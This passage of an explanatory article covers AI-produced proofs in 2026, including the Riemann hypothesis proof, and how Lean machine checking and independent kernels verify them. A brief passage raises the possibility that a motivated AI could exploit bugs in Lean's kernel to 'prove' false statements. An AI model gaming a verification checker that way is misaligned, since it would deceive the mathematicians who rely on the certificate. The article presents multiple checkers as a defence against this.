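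Three months later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration with different complaints. Tao (2026) published the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists grant that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields, and they never suggest that the proofs are usually wrong. They object that companies treat those problems as a benchmark, when mathematicians value a solution mainly for the understanding that comes with it. They also complain that companies often rush to announce results without a proper write-up or due credit to earlier work.

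The medallists were right about what AI can do. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about distances between points in the plane, and nine mathematicians verified the argument. In July Alpöge announced that he had used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps. A proof checker confirmed it within a day. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. AI had proved major open results by late 2026, so He's warning cannot depend on AI usually being wrong.

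The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's October release, saying that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson defended the release and called the day one of the biggest in mathematical history. He replied that open problems are there for anyone to solve, even "a hated corporation", and that nobody had shown why holding back would serve the public.

Aaronson's defence doesn't resolve the worry about trust. He wrote that apparently no human had yet understood "just about *any*" of the proofs. He was "pretty sure" of the Unique Games proof, and cited its Lean certificate as evidence.

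### Human proofs fail too

Even some of the best mathematicians make mistakes too. In June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had been open for more than 350 years. Nick Katz, who refereed the manuscript that summer, asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles repaired it in September 1994 with help from Richard Taylor, so anyone judging the proof in late 1993 would have seen one of the century's great proofs as a failure.

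Some human errors last much longer. Kakaes reports that an influential 1996 paper claimed to show that the six-dimensional sphere has no complex structure. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong, and it may have discouraged people from looking for the structure that Claude found.

Mistakes in some proofs are therefore not a fair reason to dismiss AI mathematics. But the gap in Wiles's proof came to light because the journal had assigned six referees to a single manuscript. First Proof needed thirty referees for 39 short answers. At two referee reports per paper, OpenAI's October release would need 1,444 reports.

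## What does Ono want done, and does machine checking meet the worry?

Ken Ono wants software to check proofs step by step, with people making the final decision. That would address much of Yang-Hui He's worry, because a confident tone doesn't affect a program that checks logic. But people would still have to confirm that the program had checked the intended statement, and a successful check doesn't explain why a result is true.

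### What Ono has proposed since joining Axiom

Ono became Axiom Math's founding mathematician in late 2025, on leave from the University of Virginia. Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, is his former student. In April 2026 Ono told Physics Today that language models are "the most awesome librarians you could ever face". He said they are reliable for a large share of queries but make mistakes, and asked whether anyone would want their librarian to be their neurosurgeon. He looks to Lean to check arguments, and likes to think of it as "the math teacher".

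Ono wants Axiom's tools to give "absolute confidence that a mathematical statement is or is not correct". In the same answer he said that he was not advocating "that humans be removed from the adjudication process". He didn't explain what mathematicians would adjudicate once a program had given them absolute confidence. They could, for example, judge whether the program had checked the right statement.

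Ono made his remark about cheap knowledge and expensive verification in the video interview that YesPress wrote up, while comparing language models to a librarian who has probably seen everything ever written. In Physics Today he made only the point about cheap knowledge, in an answer about education.

Ono owns shares in Axiom, which sells verification, so he has a financial interest in this argument. Axiom also pays him a salary. Investors valued the company at $1.6 billion in early 2026. Physics Today first reported that Ono said he had no equity, then corrected the article after he clarified that he did.

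### How Lean checks a proof

A mathematician or an AI system using Lean writes the statement of a theorem as code, then writes the proof as code too. Lean's website includes this short example, which says that the factorial of every natural number is positive:

```
theorem factorial_pos : ∀ n, 0 < n ! := by
  intro n; induction n <;> grind [factorial]
```

The text between the first colon and the ":=" sign states that zero is less than n! for every n. The rest is the proof. It takes an arbitrary n and uses induction, which means proving the case n = 0 and then showing that each case implies the next. The word "grind" calls an automated tool, which finishes both cases using the definition of a factorial.

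Nobody has to trust that tool, because Lean turns the finished proof into elementary logical steps and a small program called the kernel checks them all. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that a proof counts only once the kernel has accepted it. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, and an author can't skip a hard step by writing "clearly".

The false proof that 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + ... equals −1 would fail in Lean, because its author would have to prove the unstated assumption that the sum is finite.

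### Axiom's papers and formalizations

Axiom's main system is AxiomProver. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, published in May 2026, researchers give it a problem in ordinary language. It translates the problem into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step. Mathematicians then write a conventional paper to go with the formal proof. Ono said the system had in some cases solved an open research problem by itself in roughly 24 hours.

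Ono promotes this pairing of a readable paper with a Lean proof. He told Axios that Axiom was, to its knowledge, the first to bring the practice into journals "in this explicit way". Axiom said that five leading journals had accepted its proofs, with human-written articles, and that more papers were under review. Axios did not name the journals. The acceptances are a good sign that the papers are readable and interesting, but they are weaker evidence about the software, since referees had a human-written article to judge.

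In November 2026 Axiom announced four much larger formalizations, which Kakaes lists. They cover the classification of finite simple groups, the Weil conjectures, a huge open-source textbook on algebraic geometry called the Stacks Project, and seven chapters of a textbook on cluster algebras. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and no one person had fully understood it. Axiom says it found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers along the way. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, said the company had "done impressive things". Mathlib is Lean's main library of formal mathematics, and human experts check what goes into it.

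Formal proofs have also become much faster to produce. Kakaes reports that Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September and could do the same work in 30 hours by November. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) links to instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers. Ono's remark that verification is expensive is therefore becoming less true of the logical steps, though it still holds for the parts that people have to do.

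### Does the code prove what the paper claims?

A Lean check certifies only the formalized statement, which may differ from the one in the paper. About 45 percent of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog. Of the 290 theorems with code, about 38 (roughly 13 percent) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem.

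One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers even the corollary impressive, and he points out that OpenAI never said the code covered the whole result. But a reader who hears that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume the code covers everything and decide not to check the proof, as they might if the author were famous.

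Mistakes in a formal statement can also be very small. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at a glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. This slip would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false version. A slip that made the statement weaker but still true would be more dangerous, because someone could prove it.

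For some theorems, just reading the statement takes a lot of work. Axiom's version of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Many of those lines define the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. As of mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully. He wrote that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it.

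This argument has some force, though it sounds circular. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the claim that the list is complete would be false, and no proof should exist. But the argument doesn't rule out a definition that is too loose, because a list with extra groups on it would still be complete, and Lean would accept the weaker theorem.

Software can help with part of this problem. Somebody writes a short file containing only the intended statement, using definitions from a trusted library. A comparison tool then confirms that the theorem proved in the large body of code matches the one in the short file. Another command lists the axioms the proof uses, in case the author has assumed the conclusion. A person then has much less to read, but still has to judge whether the statement in the short file is the intended one.

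Hong acknowledges in Latent Space's *Scaling Past Informal AI* that "humans are bad at specifying everything we want." She exaggerates when she says that anything people can specify can be proven, since many precisely stated conjectures are false.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Lean experts Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI but warn that a rushed attempt to formalize everything would probably do "lasting damage". They had a recent example in May, when Meta released what it described as formalizations of 26 mathematics textbooks, which Kakaes reports were riddled with errors.

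### Could the checker be wrong?

Lean's kernel is a program too, and it has had bugs. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) notes that past bugs allowed proofs of 0 = 1. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly use such bugs to "prove" something false. Breitner, who works on Lean, says that AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, but he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked.

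The usual precaution is to run the same proof through several independently written checkers, in the hope that they don't share a bug. In October, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean would come with four extra checkers. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, along with a formal proof that con-leche cannot accept a contradiction. The guarantee isn't quite absolute, because that proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent and relies on Lean's official kernel to check it. Still, a false proof would now have to get past several programs written in different languages.

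Machine checking has a good record so far. When Aaronson wrote on 20 November, nobody had needed to retract any AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October had no Lean code.

### Three results and three kinds of evidence

Three of 2026's biggest AI results show how much the evidence for a theorem can vary. A reader can confirm the first by direct calculation. For the second, most people rely on experts who have read the proof, and for the third everyone relied on machines, at least at first.

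The first is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Levent Alpöge announced in July. The conjecture, from 1939, is about polynomial maps, which move each point to a new position given by polynomials in its coordinates. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture says that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the original, so two points can never land in the same place. With a single coordinate the conjecture holds, because the graph of a polynomial with a constant nonzero slope is a straight line, which never takes the same value twice.

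Alpöge and Claude found a map in higher dimensions that breaks the rule. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same destination. A reader can check this by computing the determinant and substituting the three points into the formulas, without having to trust Claude, Alpöge or even Lean. But the calculation doesn't explain why such a map exists. Akhil Mathew, the Chicago mathematician who suggested the problem to Alpöge, said that one can check that it is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

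The other two results concern prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error in a simple estimate of how many primes lie below n never grows much faster than √n. In October OpenAI's model proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Under the full hypothesis, certain zeros of a function all lie on a single line, and the model proved that they lie within 3/8 of it. This limits the error to about n to the power 7/8, compared with about n to the power 1/2 under the full hypothesis. For n = 10¹⁶, ignoring smaller factors, those limits are roughly 10¹⁴ and 10⁸.

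Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts worked through this proof themselves. They included Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University and Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, who had pioneered techniques that the proof partly relied on. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and the familiar ideas probably made it easier to read. Most other mathematicians will have to take the experts' word for it, but they can question the experts, who can explain how the argument works.

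The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis arrived on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable account. Alpöge, who had again worked with Claude, released a short note that only sketches the strategy. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the note at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge wrote that he expected the argument to be "massively simplified, likely immediately".

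By that evening Andrew Sutherland of MIT had posted results from a long series of tests of the code, run with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker called nanoda accepted the whole proof in just under 28 minutes.

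The next day the volunteers and organisations behind Lean certified the result. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same proof file. Two comparison tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which number theorists had already vetted. Several checkers then accepted the proof, including con-leche and some third-party ones. They checked an exported copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

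Claude therefore contributed to the proof and to one of the checkers, and helped run Sutherland's tests. But other people repeated the checks with software that Claude did not write, so the result does not depend on trusting Claude. The evidence for the statement is also better than for Axiom's classification, because Mathlib already contained a vetted version of the statement.

Repeating such checks takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most people who accept the Riemann proof are therefore trusting the many others who ran the programs, most of whom have no stake in the result.

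### Does a proof have to be readable?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof nobody can follow is missing something essential. They say a proof lets people believe a theorem without relying on anyone's testimony, because in principle they can check it themselves. Ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, but mathematicians can understand, discuss and repair them. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that a proof should be intelligible and shareable and should give people insight, a standard that 17 million lines of code do not meet.

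Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, had answered a similar complaint in September in his reply to the Fields medallists' declaration. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that ideas of what counts as a valid proof have always changed. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, although the proof is too long for any one person to absorb fully. He writes that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to understand what an AI system produces, as it sometimes does with human work.

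Nguyen is right that mathematics never required one person to grasp a whole proof. But people wrote each part of the classification and understood it at the time, whereas most of the Riemann proof had not been read by anyone when Alpöge released it. Four days later Buzzard, who has spent years promoting Lean, reportedly said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

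Machine checking can also settle doubts about proofs that people wrote. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. Kakaes reports that a formal check confirmed the proof in November 2026.

De Toffoli and Duede's objection therefore mostly differs from that of He, who feared that people would accept wrong answers because a model sounded sure of itself. The programs would have rejected a false step in the Riemann proof however confidently Claude had written it, so nobody had to accept the proof because of how Claude sounded. But mathematicians lack an explanation, and Aaronson expects that reconstructing the ideas will take them years. Terence Tao wants the profession to reward that work more. McBurnett quotes him as saying that a result eventually needs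 "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Ono doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the Jacobian, quasi-Riemann or Riemann results. In May he called an earlier OpenAI result about distances between points in the plane an "exciting development". He described Axiom's work as "complementary, but different" because it pairs formal proofs with readable ones. The Riemann release included the formal proof but not the paper.
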